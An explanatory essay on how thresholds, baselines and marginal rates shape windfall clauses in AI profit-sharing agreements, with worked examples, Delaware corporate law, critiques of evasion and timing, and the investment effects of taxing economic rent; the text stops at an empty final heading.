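# Setting thresholds and baselines for windfall clauses in AI profit-sharing agreements

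## What a windfall clause is, and what its threshold and baseline do

A windfall clause is an advance commitment by a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) to give away part of its gains if they become extraordinarily large. Below that level, the company owes little or nothing. Proponents envision a future in which a few companies capture much of the wealth that AI creates while many people lose their livelihoods. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the idea in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford, and suggested that large payments begin once a company's yearly profit passes 1% of world output.

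In *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in October 2026 that leading AI companies had begun sketching plans to share their wealth as they prepared to sell shares on the stock market. How much wealth such a plan shares, and when, depends heavily on its threshold and baseline. The threshold is the level at which the obligation to share begins or rises. The baseline is the figure from which the parties measure the gain.

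A windfall clause is an agreement between a signatory, the company that promises to pay, and a distributor, the body that receives the money and passes it on. The distributor could be a new fund or trust. *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, a series of forum posts about drafting such agreements, also allows the signatory to be a non-profit or a government body. Who should ultimately benefit is undecided. The money could fund equal payments to everyone alive, health programmes in poor countries or support for displaced workers.

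In a 2019 talk, O'Keefe, the lawyer who led the Oxford project, described the clause as an "ex ante commitment", one that companies accept before any of them is close to earning windfall profits. He also wanted it to bind them by contract, at least in theory, so that it would be more than a gesture. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast this with the case of Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company that made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 the company, worried about criticism and nationalisation, offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor declined it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. A signatory to a windfall clause would owe the money even if the timing was inconvenient.

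The earliest version that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause* cites is a passage in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He imagined a company whose profits would go to its shareholders up to some very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, with only the excess going to humanity at large. A company that earned $1.2 trillion would leave $1 trillion to its shareholders and share $200 billion. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company practically nothing, since any given company is extremely unlikely to exceed the ceiling. He applied the same idea to states, suggesting that a country whose output exceeded, say, 90% of the world's would share the excess. The passage therefore contains two kinds of threshold, a fixed sum of money and a share of a changing total, which behave differently as an economy grows.

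### How a clause differs from a tax and from a gift of shares

A windfall clause can work almost exactly like a tax in its arithmetic. O'Keefe compared it with income tax, where people who earn more pay a higher rate on the top part of their earnings. The International Monetary Fund's working paper *Excess Profits Taxes* (2022) recounts how several European countries, Canada and the United States taxed unusually high profits around the First World War. But a legislature imposes a tax, can change it later, and tends to spend the proceeds on its own residents, while a company chooses to adopt a windfall clause, fixes the terms before it knows the outcome, and can direct the money across borders.

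O’Keefe and colleagues argue for the clause mainly on grounds of political feasibility, because they saw little prospect of a tax whose proceeds would reach the whole world. They do not offer it as a replacement for taxation, and they grant that democratic institutions have more legitimacy and that states have stronger means of making companies pay. Governments can still tax the profits a clause covers, and O’Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a well-designed and widely accepted global tax should supersede the clause, so that a company does not pay twice. Companies can also propose a tax themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in June 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* (2026). Unlike a clause, which binds a company once it signs, a proposed tax has no legal force until lawmakers pass it.

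An unconditional gift of shares has no threshold, because the recipient owns part of the company from the first day and gains from any rise in its value. When Google went public in 2004, it announced that it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and it did so the next year. O'Keefe and colleagues see advantages in an immediate stake because the company gets used to sharing while the sums are small, and new investors know from the start what they are buying.

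The drawback of giving away shares is the cost. If a company worth $1 trillion gives away 5% of its shares, its owners part with $50 billion today. If it instead promises to pay $50 billion in circumstances that have a 1% chance of arising, the expected cost is $500 million, or less after discounting for the delay. A company might therefore sign a windfall clause but refuse to give away shares, though the clause may never pay out. A company can also combine the two. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) pairs an initial pledge of shares with further steps if the company's value rises far enough.

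### The four choices in every clause

Whoever drafts a clause has to choose a trigger measure, which is the quantity to compare with the threshold. They choose a baseline, and then a threshold, often as a fraction or multiple of that baseline. Lastly they choose a marginal rate: the share owed on the next dollar of gain, as opposed to the share owed on the whole. In its simplest form the resulting formula, which O’Keefe and colleagues call a windfall function, is:

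amount owed = r × (M − k × B) when M is above k × B, and zero otherwise

Here M is the trigger measure, B the baseline, k the multiple that turns the baseline into a threshold, and r the marginal rate. In Bostrom's version, M is annual profit, the threshold is a flat trillion dollars, and r is 100%. The 100% rate is a weakness because shareholders would gain nothing from profit above the threshold and managers would have little reason to pursue it. O'Keefe and colleagues require that a signatory always be better off earning more, which rules out a 100% rate.

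The usual candidates for the trigger measure are profit, sales and company value. Sales are everything customers pay the company in a year. Profit is what remains of sales after costs, and O'Keefe and colleagues count it before income tax. A company can have enormous sales and no profit, so under a clause based on sales, it could owe money it does not have. Company value is the current price of all the company's shares. It reflects the profits investors expect in later years, so it can pass a threshold long before those profits arrive. O'Keefe and colleagues find it promising because managers cannot easily lower it without angering shareholders, though they note that it could also leave a company owing money in a year without profit.

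The baseline most closely associated with the windfall clause is gross world product (GWP), the sum of all countries' gross domestic product in a year. GWP is used because a sum that looks like a windfall today might look modest in a much richer world. The Future of Life Institute's interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* emphasizes profit relative to the global economy. A baseline can also come from the company's own history, such as its average profit over some earlier years or its value on a given date.

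Economists would often prefer a third kind of baseline, the normal return, which is the return investors need to supply capital at a given risk. Profit above the normal return is economic rent, and in principle a company could lose some of it and still find the investment worth making. Suppose two companies each earn $100 billion and investors in both require 10% a year. If the first has $1 trillion of capital at work, its normal return is $100 billion and it earns no rent. If the second has $200 billion, its normal return is $20 billion and the other $80 billion is rent. A threshold set in dollars of profit, or as a share of GWP, treats the two companies alike.

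A threshold can be a kink, where only the marginal rate rises and a company that earns slightly more owes slightly more, or a notch, where the total owed jumps. Suppose the threshold is $275 billion and the rate is 20%. With a kink, a company that earns $276 billion owes 20% of the last billion, or $0.2 billion. With a notch that applies the rate to the whole profit, the same company owes $55.2 billion and keeps $220.8 billion, though it would have kept all $275 billion if it had earned a billion less. It would have to earn about $344 billion to keep $275 billion after paying. Managers of a company with profits between $275 billion and $344 billion would do better to hold reported profit down, for instance by spending on equipment the company does not need. O'Keefe and colleagues give this as a reason to make total obligations rise smoothly.

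### A worked example

An imaginary company earns $100 billion in the year it signs a clause (year 0), then $200 billion, $300 billion and $400 billion over the next three years. Gross world product (GWP) is $110 trillion in year 0 and grows by 5% a year in money terms. The company shares 20% of its profits above a threshold. For convenience, the example takes its threshold from *The intelligence dividend*, a forum proposal in which sharing starts at 0.25% of GWP, or about $275 billion in year 0. The table compares that threshold with one fixed at $275 billion and with two based on the company's own past profits.

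| Threshold | Level in year 1 | Level in year 2 | Level in year 3 | Sharing starts | Owed over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $275bn | $275bn | $275bn | $275bn | Year 2 | $30bn |
| 0.25% of GWP | $289bn | $303bn | $318bn | Year 3 | $16bn |
| 1.5 times profit in year 0 | $150bn | $150bn | $150bn | Year 1 | $90bn |
| 1.5 times profit in the previous year | $150bn | $300bn | $450bn | Year 1, then stops | $10bn |

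The first two thresholds are identical on the day of signing. By year 2, growth in the world economy has raised the GWP threshold to $303 billion, just above the company's profit, so sharing starts a year later than under the fixed sum. The result is sensitive to the growth rate. At 4% a year, the threshold in year 2 would be $297 billion and sharing would start then. At 15%, it would reach $418 billion in year 3, and the company would owe nothing in the whole period, even though very fast growth is one of the scenarios that windfall clauses are for. A defender of the GWP baseline can reply that the clause should measure the company's share of the world economy, which really is smaller in that scenario, but this may not satisfy people who have just lost their jobs.

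A threshold based on past profits makes the company owe money sooner and owe more, but only if the baseline is fixed. In the last row, the baseline rises with the company's profits, and the obligation disappears in year 2 even though profit has tripled since signing. A fixed baseline still depends on when the company signs. If the same company had signed a year later, with profits of $200 billion, its threshold would have been $300 billion and it would have owed nothing until year 3. A company that signs while it is losing money has no usable profit baseline. Neither Bostrom's trillion-dollar threshold nor a threshold of 1% of gross world product, about $1.27 trillion by year 3, would trigger an obligation for this company.

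### Too low or too late

A low threshold can take money from a company that is still growing fast and might have spent it on research and data centres, as with the $90 billion in the third row. The loss could also start before any payment falls due, since investors who expect a clause to take part of their return may put their money elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues call it a valid concern that capital would move to competitors who have not signed, and they say that a clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates perverse incentives. They suggest letting a signatory pay in shares instead of cash, so that it could still offer new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. They answer the separate worry that a clause would weaken a company's incentive to innovate by saying that it affects only profits so unlikely that they make up very little of what the company is worth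 today. Bostrom's claim that the promise is nearly free rests on the same point. Both arguments depend on a threshold that the company is unlikely to reach, so they weaken as the threshold comes down.

Another reply does not depend on remoteness. According to Fortune, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that once AI has transformed the economy, encouraging growth will matter less than making sure that everybody gains from it. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly argue that once windfall profits exist, distribution matters more than further innovation. This may well be right once such profits exist, but it gives less support to a threshold that a company would cross earlier, while the investment that creates the wealth is still under way.

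A high threshold avoids most of that trouble, but companies may never reach it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept this, saying that they designed the clause for a narrow set of improbable futures and that other policies should deal with the rest. Huang and Manning object in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* that by the time a windfall clause is needed, those who control the AI economy may be powerful enough to evade it. They would rather spread ownership, skills and access to the technology beforehand. If they are right, a threshold can be too high even if a company eventually crosses it.

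The parties also can't wait to set the threshold until they know more. A company with a clear prospect of windfall profits would give up far more by signing, so it is less likely to sign. They therefore have to base the threshold on early estimates of how much investment it would deter, how likely companies are to reach it, and whether anyone could still make them pay when they do.

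## The 2020 proposal to start at one per cent of world output

O'Keefe and colleagues built a full schedule of rates around their threshold of 1% of gross world product (GWP). They meant the schedule as an illustration, and O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute in 2020 that he would be very surprised if it turned out to be the right one. But it is precise enough to calculate with, and most of the reasons behind it also apply to other thresholds.

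In a shorter companion paper, O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. An accountant could not tell from a company's books whether its profit meets that definition, but could check whether it exceeds 1% of gross world product. That test ignores the source of the profit, so a signatory that exceeded the threshold by selling oil would owe as much as one that earned the same profit from AI.

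### The schedule of rates

The trigger measure is a company's yearly profit before income tax, including the profits of its subsidiaries, divided by GWP for the same year. The rates work like those of an income tax. In the table, p is profit and the formulas give the total owed, both as percentages of GWP.

| Profit (p), % of GWP | Marginal rate | Total owed, % of GWP | Share of all profit owed at the top of the bracket |
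|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1% | 0.01 × (p − 0.1) | 0.9% |
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1) | 18.1% |
| 10 to 100 | 50% | 1.809 + 0.5 × (p − 10) | 46.8% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company whose profit equals 2% of GWP. The company owes nothing on the first 0.1%. On the next 0.9% it owes one hundredth, which is 0.009% of GWP, and on the remaining 1% it owes a fifth, which is 0.2% of GWP. The total is 0.209% of GWP, about a tenth of the company's profit. Nearly all of the payment comes from profit above the 1% threshold.

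Their other example is in dollars and takes place in 2060, close to the median date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to outperform people at all economically relevant tasks. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had forecast a GWP of $268 trillion for that year, in 2010 dollars. An imaginary signatory earns $5 trillion:

- It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of GWP.
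- It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion.
- It owes 20% of the last $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10% of the company's profit. Americans gave less than that to charity in the whole of 2018.

### The six criteria

O’Keefe and colleagues wanted the schedule to meet six criteria, which they call transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness.

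Transparency means that outsiders can easily tell what a signatory owes and whether it has paid. The brackets help because most people know them from income tax. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that his team considered several other designs but chose a simple one because the public, not only the signatories, should be able to understand the contract. The contract can also name a body such as the World Bank to supply the figure for GWP, which leaves less room for disputes.

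The proposal measures profit against GWP so that the amount owed depends on the size of the world economy, a property called scale-sensitivity. The OECD forecast does not account for advanced AI. If AI had doubled world output to $536 trillion by 2060, the 1% threshold would be $5.36 trillion. The company with $5 trillion of profit would fall below it and owe about $45 billion instead of $488 billion on the same profit.

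The 20% and 50% rates provide for adequacy, meaning payments large enough to matter. The 20% rate is slightly below the 21% American federal tax on company profits, so a company far above the threshold would in effect pay tax twice.

The 1% rate on profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP serves the criterion of pre-windfall commitment. It costs a signatory little, since a typical company among America's 500 largest already gave about 1% of its pre-tax earnings to charity. At 2018 levels of output, the most a company could owe in this bracket was $7.7 billion, on a profit of $858 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted payments to start early so that the signatory would get used to paying and the distributor would set up its procedures while little money was at stake. They also reasoned that a company that had paid for several years would find it hard to persuade a court that it had never intended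 to be bound. These benefits depend on profits rising slowly enough for the company to spend some years in the bracket. They thought a quick jump from below 0.1% to above 1% unlikely, but such a jump is easier to imagine in the futures for which they designed the clause than in ordinary times.

To keep incentives aligned, a signatory must always be better off earning more. No marginal rate exceeds 50%, so the company keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. The marginal rate rises twentyfold when profits reach 1% of gross world product, but the total owed does not jump, so the threshold is a kink rather than a notch.

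The last criterion, competitiveness, means that signatories can keep up with rivals that have not signed. The high threshold largely ensures this, because only a company that is already extraordinarily successful owes a large sum. A company that reaches the 50% rate would have hardly any rivals left, because earning 10% of GWP at a 20% profit margin would require sales equal to half of world output.

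Adequacy and competitiveness conflict, and below the threshold the schedule favours competitiveness. A company whose profit is exactly 1% of gross world product owes less than 1% of that profit.

### Where companies stood in 2018

O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company with profits above 0.1% of GWP. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of that year's GWP of $85.8 trillion. Had it signed the clause, Aramco would have owed about $250 million. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's profits at about 0.06% of GWP, although the figures they cite give 0.069%. Both companies' profits are reported after tax, but the clause counts profit before tax, so their shares of GWP would be higher under the clause.

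According to the 2020 proposal, no company's profit had ever reached 1% of gross world product. In 2018 that threshold was $858 billion, nearly eight times Aramco's profit that year. At the end of 2024, the most profitable company in the world was still several hundred billion dollars short, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust*.

### Why directors could legally agree

A company's directors manage it on behalf of its shareholders, who might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe recalled in the Future of Life Institute interview that doubts about this had kept researchers at Oxford from developing Bostrom's idea until he looked into the law in 2018.

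He and his co-authors concentrate on Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. Delaware lets companies give to charity, and its judges defer to directors who have no conflict of interest, have informed themselves and rationally believe that a decision serves the company. The goodwill from a gift can be enough of a benefit. Judges expect the size of a gift to be reasonable and have used the limit on tax deductions for company donations, which was 10% of taxable income, as a guide, though not a strict one. In the only Delaware case on the point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum for the chief executive's own art collection. The parties disagreed about whether the gift was 7% of the company's net income or between 15% and 17%, and the court did not decide which figure was right.

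Payments under the clause could well exceed this guide. A company with profits of 5% of gross world product would owe 16% of those profits. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it, which is low because the payments are unlikely and far off.

"The Windfall Clause" compares a firm's promise to share future windfall profits with stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. In 2005 Facebook granted options to Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and the options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth little when Facebook granted them, though the payout looks absurd in hindsight as pay for the head of such a small company. Nobody doubts that the law allows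 such awards.

The promise still has to bring the company some benefit. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to improve relations with customers and governments and to help with recruitment. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid wages 38% lower than companies with a poor one. A shareholder who waited to sue until the payments fell due would face another obstacle, since Delaware courts very rarely cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, in this case the distributor. Still, no court has ruled on a windfall clause, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that judges may depart from precedent when they meet such an unusual contract.

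### What the promise costs on the day of signing

To show how low the expected cost could be, O'Keefe and colleagues return to the company that owes $488.12 billion in 2060. They suppose that in 2019 it had a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, which they regard as optimistic, and that it would then owe the same sum every year forever. They discount the payments at 10% a year, roughly the return that investors in internet software companies require. The promise would cost $64.9 billion in 2019 if the windfall were certain, so with a 1% chance it costs $649 million. For comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

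The calculation discounts future payments incorrectly. A dollar invested at 10% grows to $1.10 in a year, so a payment should be divided by 1.1 for each year of delay. The proposal multiplies by 0.9 instead, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about 11.1%, and the difference compounds over 41 years or more. Dividing by 1.1 gives a discounted cost of $107.9 billion if the windfall is certain and an expected cost of about $1.08 billion, which is 2.6 times Gilead's donation instead of 1.6 times.

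Correcting the error weakens the argument only slightly, since a large technology company could afford a one-time cost of $1.08 billion. The assumptions affect the result more. At a discount rate of 5%, the expected cost would be $13.9 billion. The assumption that payments stay constant forever is also crude, as O'Keefe and his co-authors acknowledge.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the promise can cost the company little and still be worth much to the public, because a company discounts distant payments far more steeply than society should. This seems right. Without discounting, a 1% chance of receiving $488 billion a year from 2060 on has an expected value of $4.9 billion a year. They also suggest that the promise could calm public fears about AI even if it never pays out, but this is harder to believe when the chance of payment is only 1%.

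The same calculation gives a high expected cost for a company with a good chance of reaching the threshold. If the chance were 10% and the payments began in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion. O'Keefe told the Future of Life Institute that a company very close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, probably could not justify the commitment to its shareholders.

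A threshold that companies expect to cross therefore needs another legal defence, and the 10% guide may provide one. If a company owes 20% of its profit above a threshold and nothing below it, the payment reaches 10% of total profit only when profit is twice the threshold. Under the 2020 schedule, which also includes small early payments, it does so when profit is about 1.9% of GWP. Up to that point, directors could defend the payment, even in hindsight, as a normal company gift, though a very large one. They would still have to show that the company gets something in return, which is harder when the company is likely to have to pay.

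### Variants of the schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues left much of the design open. Drafters could change the number of brackets or let the rate rise smoothly, though a smooth curve would be harder for the public to follow. They could also measure profit in dollars instead of as a share of GWP, but this would ignore economic growth.

O'Keefe himself leaned towards a trigger based on the company's market value. He said in the Future of Life Institute interview that profit is harder to track than it looks, because managers can lower it by spending more or moving money around.

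The terms could also depend on a company's chance of a windfall when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with a better chance might promise less, because the same promise has a higher expected cost for it. A company with a 10% chance could promise a tenth as much as one with a 1% chance and bear the same expected cost. This might persuade the companies whose signatures matter most to sign, but it would also mean that the companies most likely to pay would owe the least.

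A signatory could owe shares instead of cash. It might give a non-profit contingent convertible bonds, which would turn into shares if the company's profit or market value rose past a certain level. The other shareholders would then own a smaller part of the company, and the non-profit would have a claim on its later profits, even in years when profit fell back below the threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer non-voting shares, partly because Delaware law places extra duties on directors who hand over control of a company.

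A company could also cap what each share can earn and pass on the excess, much as OpenAI did when it limited its first investors to 100 times their investment. A cap directly addresses the problem of a few shareholders becoming immensely rich. But it also creates a group of shareholders who can receive no further dividends, which O'Keefe and his co-authors expected to cause practical and legal complications.

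The schedule gives no credit for taxes, so a company in the 20% bracket that also pays the 21% federal tax might give up as much as 41 cents of its next dollar. In the companion paper, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest relieving a company of its obligations if its payments under the clause and its taxes together exceed some reasonable level. The longer report instead suggests that an independent international body decide whether a new tax should replace part of what the company owes.

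### The objection that no company will reach the threshold

Some critics doubt that any company will ever earn 1% of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that risk but hoped that later versions would set obligations neither too likely nor too unlikely to come due. O'Keefe added in the interview that signatories lose nothing if a clause never takes effect, apart from the effort of setting it up.

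O'Keefe also mentioned a more awkward possibility for the proposal, that AI might produce enormous profits for the technology industry as a whole without any one company earning a windfall. Suppose that five companies each earn profits of 0.9% of GWP. Their combined profits are 4.5% of GWP, but they owe only 0.04% in total. A single company with the same total profit would owe 0.709%, almost 18 times as much. O'Keefe thought that drafters could adapt the clause to some such cases. For instance, they could add the signatories' profits together before applying the rates, but a company might then owe money because its rivals had done well.

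### The objection that companies will evade the clause

A company that owes hundreds of billions of dollars under the clause has a strong incentive to avoid paying, and O'Keefe and colleagues discuss ways it might try. The company could book its profits in a subsidiary that has not signed, so they propose that the clause bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. It could also pay the money out to shareholders before the distributor gets its share. Delaware law already restricts this, because a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts, and a binding obligation under the clause is a debt.

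The company could also sell its AI to a buyer that has not signed the clause. Suppose the AI is worth $9 trillion and the clause would take two-thirds of that, a larger share than the 2020 schedule ever could. The shareholders' part is then worth $3 trillion. If the company sold the AI for $4 trillion, the sale price would count as profit and the clause would take its share, leaving the shareholders worse off than if the company had kept the AI. They gain only if the buyer pays more than $9 trillion, in which case the distributor gains too. This argument works as long as everybody knows what the AI is worth. The clause gives less protection against an early sale, when the price is still low.

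Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, doubted that careful drafting could be enough. In a critique written in 2020 that appeared in 2022 as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a signatory with an annual profit of $11 trillion. The company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. The people drafting the clause, long before any windfall, might have $10 million, a millionth as much.

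Leike looked for lawsuits as lopsided as this and found none. When American states sued the tobacco companies, their legal fees came to more than $8 billion, so at a ratio of a million to one the companies would have spent only about $8,000 on their defence. In a British libel case, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars against two campaigners who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, although the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later found that their trial had been unfair.

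Leike says his numbers are made up, and his $10 trillion figure fits Bostrom's original version, in which a company gives up all profit above $1 trillion, but is too high for the 2020 schedule. In the $268 trillion economy of the earlier example, a company with $11 trillion of profit would owe about $1.7 trillion under the 2020 schedule and would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid a year's payment. The clause would still be vulnerable at this lower figure, because the company could outspend a $10 million drafting budget by about 170,000 to one.

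A reader's comment on *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* gives a better reply, which is that extra spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, and beyond some point the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. O'Keefe similarly told the Future of Life Institute that people do win lawsuits against the United States government and very large companies. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that drafters narrow the gap in legal resources in advance by requiring the signatory to pay the distributor's legal fees, and by giving the distributor part ownership of the signatory and access to any AI that would give the signatory an advantage in court.

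These measures assume that courts still have power over the company. O'Keefe took very seriously the possibility that they might not, since a company with highly advanced AI could use it to hide its evasion or simply ignore the law. A contract can do little about that at any threshold, but a high threshold makes the problem worse because the company is at its most powerful when the large payments begin.

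### The objection that the payments come too late

Huang and Manning had already raised the worry that the clause takes effect only once a signatory is powerful enough to evade it in an earlier essay, the Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution*. They also doubted that governments would let a company grow so powerful. Sales of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the company was later broken up. Relative to the world economy, the profits of a company at the 1% threshold would be more than twice as large as Bell's sales were. Huang and Manning expect that governments would split up, regulate or even nationalise a company before it reached that size.

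The critics who object to the clause's timing also understate how much it would require companies to donate. They write that a company earning 10% of gross world product (GWP) would donate about 1.81% of its profits, but the 1.81% is a share of GWP, or about 18% of the company's profits. Their objection about timing does not depend on this figure.

Huang and Manning call their alternative predistribution. The Collective Intelligence Project essay proposes that more people own AI companies, that countries share computing power, and that developers build tools that make workers more capable instead of replacing them. In their later essay, Huang and Manning point to Norway, whose government asserted its rights over North Sea oil when companies first found it. Norway now taxes oil at 78% and puts the money into a national fund.

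O'Keefe and colleagues answer parts of this. They do not expect governments to break up an AI monopoly automatically, because American law does not forbid a monopoly obtained without anticompetitive conduct. They think nationalisation is less likely if the company has promised to share its profits worldwide, since other countries would object to losing their share. Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may still be necessary.

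The two sides also agree that someone has to establish a claim on the wealth before it arrives. They disagree about whether an early promise is enough or people also need to own something early. The 2020 schedule includes early payments, but at a rate of 1% they do little to spread wealth or power.

A lower threshold for the 20% rate would answer more of the objection. If that rate had started at 0.1% of GWP, Saudi Aramco would have owed about $5 billion on its 2018 profit instead of $250 million. That is less than 5% of the profit, well below the 10% that Delaware judges have used as a guide. But a company in Aramco's position would know when it signed that it would have to pay, so its directors could no longer tell shareholders that the promise costs almost nothing.

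## How a threshold affects investment, in economic theory

Lowering the threshold makes large payments more likely, so companies and investors have more reason to count them as a cost when they decide what to build. Economists who study the same problem in taxes on company profits find that even a high tax need not discourage investment if it falls only on economic rent, the part of profit above the normal return. A threshold in dollars, or as a share of gross world product (GWP), separates rent from normal returns only roughly. How much investment it discourages depends on its level and on which costs a company can deduct and when.

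### Why a charge on rent leaves investment unchanged

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, recommend taxing rent heavily where governments can identify it, because companies would have invested without that rent. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, notes that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and that Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

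A company whose investors require 10% a year will go ahead with a $100 project if it expects to get back at least $110 a year later. If it expects $115, the $5 above $110 is rent. A 20% charge on that rent costs the company $1 and leaves it with $114, so the project is still worth doing. If it expects exactly $110, there is no rent and it owes nothing.

A project's net present value is what its income is worth today minus what its costs are worth today. Under a tax on rent, the tax payments are worth the tax rate times that net present value, so at any rate below 100%, a project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing after it (Devereux, 2012, *Issues in the Design of Taxes on Corporate Profit*).

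An ordinary tax on profit works differently, as Hebous, Prihardini and Vernon (2022), in *Excess Profit Taxes*, the International Monetary Fund's working paper, show with a short derivation. Without any tax, a company keeps adding equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover wear and tear, δ, and the return that investors require, r. A tax on rent does not change this. An ordinary profit tax at rate t does, because the company cannot deduct the return its shareholders require. The last unit then has to earn:

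r / (1 − t) + δ

If r is 10% and t is 20%, the required return rises to 12.5%, and the company gives up every project that would return between 10% and 12.5%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Taxing corporate income* gives an example in which a 25% tax raises the required return on a safe investment from 3% to 4%.

Both figures are for projects that shareholders fund. A company that borrows can deduct the interest, so a project that earns just enough to repay the lender adds nothing to its taxable profit. The 2020 windfall clause would also give a signatory above the threshold a reason to borrow instead of selling shares, because O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax, which companies calculate after subtracting interest. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warns that this bias toward borrowing in profit taxes makes more companies likely to default in a downturn.

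### Why a fixed threshold only approximates rent

A threshold can track the normal return if it depends on how much capital a company uses. Hebous and colleagues describe a tax on a company's earnings before interest and tax, minus a fixed percentage of its total assets. Suppose the percentage is 10% and a company above the threshold buys $100 of equipment, which earns $10 a year after wear and tear. The company's threshold rises by $10, so the company owes nothing extra. If the threshold is instead $275 billion or 0.25% of gross world product (GWP), buying equipment does not change it, and at a 20% rate the company owes another $2. A threshold that doesn't depend on capital therefore exempts a great deal of rent below it and charges part of the normal return above it.

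A threshold set as a percentage of capital distorts investment unless the percentage matches the return investors require. If investors require 10% but the contract exempts profit of up to 15% of capital, the company will accept projects that return as little as 8.75%, because each new asset also exempts some of its other profit. If the contract exempts only 5%, the company will reject projects that return less than 11.25%. Managers could also overstate the value of their assets to raise the threshold. Hebous and colleagues consider this a bigger problem now than in the world wars, because more of a company's assets are patents, trademarks and other things that are hard to value.

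Drafters also have to decide whether to exempt normal returns at all. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, argue that once AI can do all essential work, nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. They conclude that only policies aimed at the ownership of this capital and the income from it will reduce inequality. Much of that income could be a normal return, in which case a clause that charged only rent would not discourage investment but would leave most of the income with the owners.

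### What one project earns under different rules

A company can also avoid paying on its normal return if it deducts the cost of an investment at the right time. The table shows a $100 project that pays back $110 a year later, with a 20% marginal rate.

| When the company deducts the $100 | It puts in | It keeps a year later | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, while above the threshold | $80 | $88 | 10% |
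| When the return arrives | $100 | $108 | 8% |
| At once, while still below the threshold | $100 | $88 | −12% |
| When the return arrives, with 10% interest added | $100 | $110 | 10% |
| At once, while above the threshold, with the return in a year below it | $80 | $110 | 37.5% |

If the company is above the threshold and deducts the $100 cost immediately, it owes $20 less that year, so it puts in only $80 of its own money. A year later it owes 20% of the $110 return, or $22, and keeps $88, which is 10% more than it put in. In effect, the distributor has paid a fifth of the cost and received a fifth of the return.

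If the company has to wait until the return arrives, it would report a profit of $10, owe $2 and keep $108. It would earn only 8%, less than its investors require, so it drops the project. The delay causes the whole shortfall, because a saving of $20 a year from now is worth only $18.18 today.

A company that grows past the threshold between the two years does much worse. It owes nothing in the year of the spending, so the deduction saves it nothing. The following year it owes $22 on the return and keeps $88, which is $12 less than it spent. The project would have to pay back $137.50 to be worth doing. Devereux's result assumes that the rate stays the same, but under a windfall clause the rate rises when the company succeeds. A schedule with several brackets causes the same problem each time the company moves into a higher one. For example, if a company deducts the cost at 20% and pays 50%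 on the return, it puts in $80 and keeps $55.

The opposite happens when profits are about to fall back below the threshold. The company saves $20 on the $100 cost and owes nothing on the return, so a project that pays back only $90 earns 12.5% on the net cost of $80. Hebous and colleagues call this gold-plating. In their example, a temporary 20% tax leads a company to make an investment that would otherwise lose money.

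Carrying deductions forward with interest solves the problem for a company that has not yet reached the threshold. The $100 deduction grows to $110 and offsets the return, so the company keeps its full 10%. Without the interest, it would earn only 8%. Hebous and colleagues find that an excess-profits tax stays neutral if companies can carry a shortfall forward with interest or the government refunds its tax value. Australia's tax on petroleum rents lets companies carry losses forward with interest at the long-term bond rate plus five percentage points.

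### Research, chips and data centres

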